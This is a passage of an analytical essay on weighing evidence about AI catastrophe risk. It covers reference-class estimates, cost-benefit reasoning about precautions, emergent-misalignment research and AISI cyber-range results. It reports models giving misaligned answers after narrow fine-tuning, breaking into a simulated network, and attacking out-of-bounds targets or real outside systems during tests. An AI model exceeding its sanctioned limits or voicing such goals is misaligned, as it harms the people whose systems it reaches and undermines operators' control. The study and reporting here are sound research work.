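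P = 0.5w + 0.001(1 − w)

A pessimist who gives the dangerous account a weight of w = 0.9 puts the probability of catastrophe at 45 per cent, and an optimist with w = 0.1 puts it at 5 per cent. Quiet years that both accounts predicted don't change either estimate, however many pass. To revise their estimates, they need evidence that is more probable under one account than the other. Evidence 20 times as probable under the dangerous account would raise the pessimist's estimate to about 50 per cent and the optimist's to about 35 per cent.

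Some evidence may increase disagreement. If an AI system finds thousands of flaws in widely used software, one person may see a weapon and another a chance to repair the flaws. Some kinds of catastrophe are also hard to confirm by definition. No finite stretch of history can confirm that humanity has permanently lost control, because people might still recover later. This problem is less serious for extinction by a stated date, which is a clearly defined event.

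The best reply to the third position is that an event can be unprecedented and still predictable. If the inhabitants of a planet that no large meteorite had ever struck saw a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could work out from physics what would happen. Its defenders accept this, but point out that the planet's inhabitants agree about gravity, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself.

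This is a fair description of the dispute over AI, but geologists have sometimes resolved disputes of the same kind. Bretz's flood and Flint's slow streams both explained the channels that crossed ridges, so studying more of those channels would have changed few minds, but only the flood explained the giant ripples. Two hypotheses that fit everything known so far may still make different predictions about something that nobody has looked at yet.

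It helps if the two sides agree in advance what to look for and how finding it should change their minds. Opponents in the debate over the dinosaurs' extinction did this in 1988 when they agreed to blind tests, one of which settled the question it was meant to answer. For AI, the two sides might agree on a capability that any catastrophe would require, and on whether finding it should raise everyone's estimate of the risk. OpenAI has done part of this for hacking. It counts a model as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. But OpenAI set this threshold for its own precautions, and sceptics never agreed that crossing it should make them more worried about extinction.

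### Estimates from reference classes

Another way to estimate the risk is to find a class of similar events and count how often they ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried this for AI with superhuman general abilities and knew of no earlier attempt. The table gives some of his figures for outcomes over fifty years.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
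|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species appears | Share of other species lost | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | Chance of extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of killing everyone | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Nearly 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

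The estimate from earlier inventions shows how little the history fixes. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count gives zero. To avoid treating extinction as impossible, Freitas-Groff began with a standard assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives an average chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

for the next one. If we count seven such inventions, the answer is 6.25 per cent. If we count 81, it is 0.61 per cent. His range is almost the same as this, so much of the result depends on whether people count broad kinds of invention or individual ones. The record also has a bias that no counting rule removes, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

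Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. His estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control were much higher, between 5 and 60 per cent. He offered all of these as starting points that people should adjust.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer with a class that suits it. The objection has force here, since the average for new intelligent species is more than a thousand times the average for other alleged threats. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. That seems right. The figures are a poor guide to the true risk, but they make it hard to use history to defend either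 near-certainty of doom or a probability of practically zero. The figures are also out of date in one respect, since AI systems can now do much that they could not do in 2023.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

The positions on the burden of proof conflict less than they seem to, because they often answer different questions. Whether to believe that a catastrophe will happen depends on the evidence. Whether to guard against it also depends on what each mistake would cost. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

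p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose the disaster would do a million units of damage. A precaution that costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. One that costs 10,000 units and removes half the risk is worth taking only if the chance is above 1 in 50. All of Freitas-Groff's average estimates would justify the first precaution, but only the higher ones would justify the second. A person can therefore support safety testing and oppose a worldwide ban on AI research without being inconsistent. Someone who puts a higher value on future generations will count the damage as larger and accept more expensive precautions at the same probability.

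Some precautions, such as monitoring AI systems and reporting accidents, are cheap enough to take before the main dispute is settled, as Cascadia's stricter building code was. Halting development could be much more expensive and could delay medical treatments, so the case for it needs better evidence.

Even a low burden of evidence has to be met. If the size of the claimed disaster were enough by itself, anyone could demand any precaution by describing something terrible enough. Velikovsky's near-collision of planets would have been catastrophic, but the energy it required ruled it out, so his hypothesis gave no reason to prepare for one. A claim of AI catastrophe needs at least a mechanism that could work and some evidence that the necessary capabilities are possible. Two lines of recent research bear on these requirements.

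### A possible mechanism

The first concerns fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the team selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. The team called this emergent misalignment.

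Betley's team also tested the obvious alternative explanations. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning alone was not responsible. The flawed code was not enough by itself either, because the effect almost disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

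Other researchers have since found similar effects, whereas the markers cited for the Younger Dryas comet were not consistently replicated. *SoK* (2025) tested 17 variants of two other models and found that the effect could also run in the opposite direction, with training on material other than code making a model's code less secure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would later produce misaligned answers. The researchers also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

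The continuity view would lead us to expect that bad training data produces bad behaviour, but not that training on flawed code produces talk of enslaving humans. Many people who worry about AI did not predict this result either. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones very surprising. People who thought that training could produce unintended goals should have been somewhat less surprised than people who thought that developers had the process under control, so the finding favours the first group, though probably not by much.

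The result is also far from a catastrophe. Even on the selected questions, only about one answer in five was misaligned, and answers about wanting power in a short conversation don't show that a model has a lasting plan to get it. Developers may also be able to limit the effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used the same insecure code and found that asking for an unwanted trait during training can keep it from appearing later. As with Bretz's flood, we should judge the parts of the claim separately. There is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but whether the same process could give a powerful system dangerous goals that nobody noticed is still an open question.

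### A capability that arrived early

The second finding is that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported this on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one, called Zero Energy, had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

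Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and was told only to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research department's systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

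*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes important gaps in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and one of Windows' main defences for passwords was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Perhaps Irregular's targets were harder, or the router mistake made AISI's easier. Until someone repeats the test without the mistake, we can't tell how much it mattered.

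Steady progress could produce a sudden jump like this one. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, had 32 steps. If a model has the same chance q of completing each step and cannot retry, its chance of finishing is q³². That is under 1 per cent for q = 0.85, about 14 per cent for q = 0.94, and 72 per cent for q = 0.99. In real attacks, models do retry and some steps are much harder than others, but a small improvement at each step can still turn almost certain failure into frequent success. Irregular's results fit this explanation, since the average success rate on separate network-attack exercises rose only from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

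The jump is therefore weak evidence against steady progress, but its timing is better evidence against slow progress. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulated a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and AISI's chief executive expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until next year. People who had predicted rapid gains in capability were more accurate here than the people who built the test.

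Evidence from the autumn is more mixed for the other part of the continuity view, that effects lag behind capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September. The delay was short, but the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, much as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

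Being able to break into a network also doesn't show that a model would do so against its operators' wishes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is more relevant to that question. Researchers asked the model only to complete a hacking evaluation and watched whether it attacked targets that were out of bounds. It attacked them more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The tests were simulations, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. But AI systems from several companies had also reached real outside systems during tests in the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

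These incidents are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since the systems exceeded limits people had meant them to keep. But a system without a hidden desire for power would do the same if it tried too hard to finish its task inside a badly sealed test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the behaviour continues when breaking out does nothing to help with the task. It should continue if the cause is a drive for power and stop if the cause is excessive zeal.

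Organisations need not wait for that answer to improve their defences. On the day AISI published its results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told them that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. Its call to respond is sound even if AI never threatens humanity as a whole, because criminals can use the same capability and most company networks are easier to enter than Zero Energy was meant to be.
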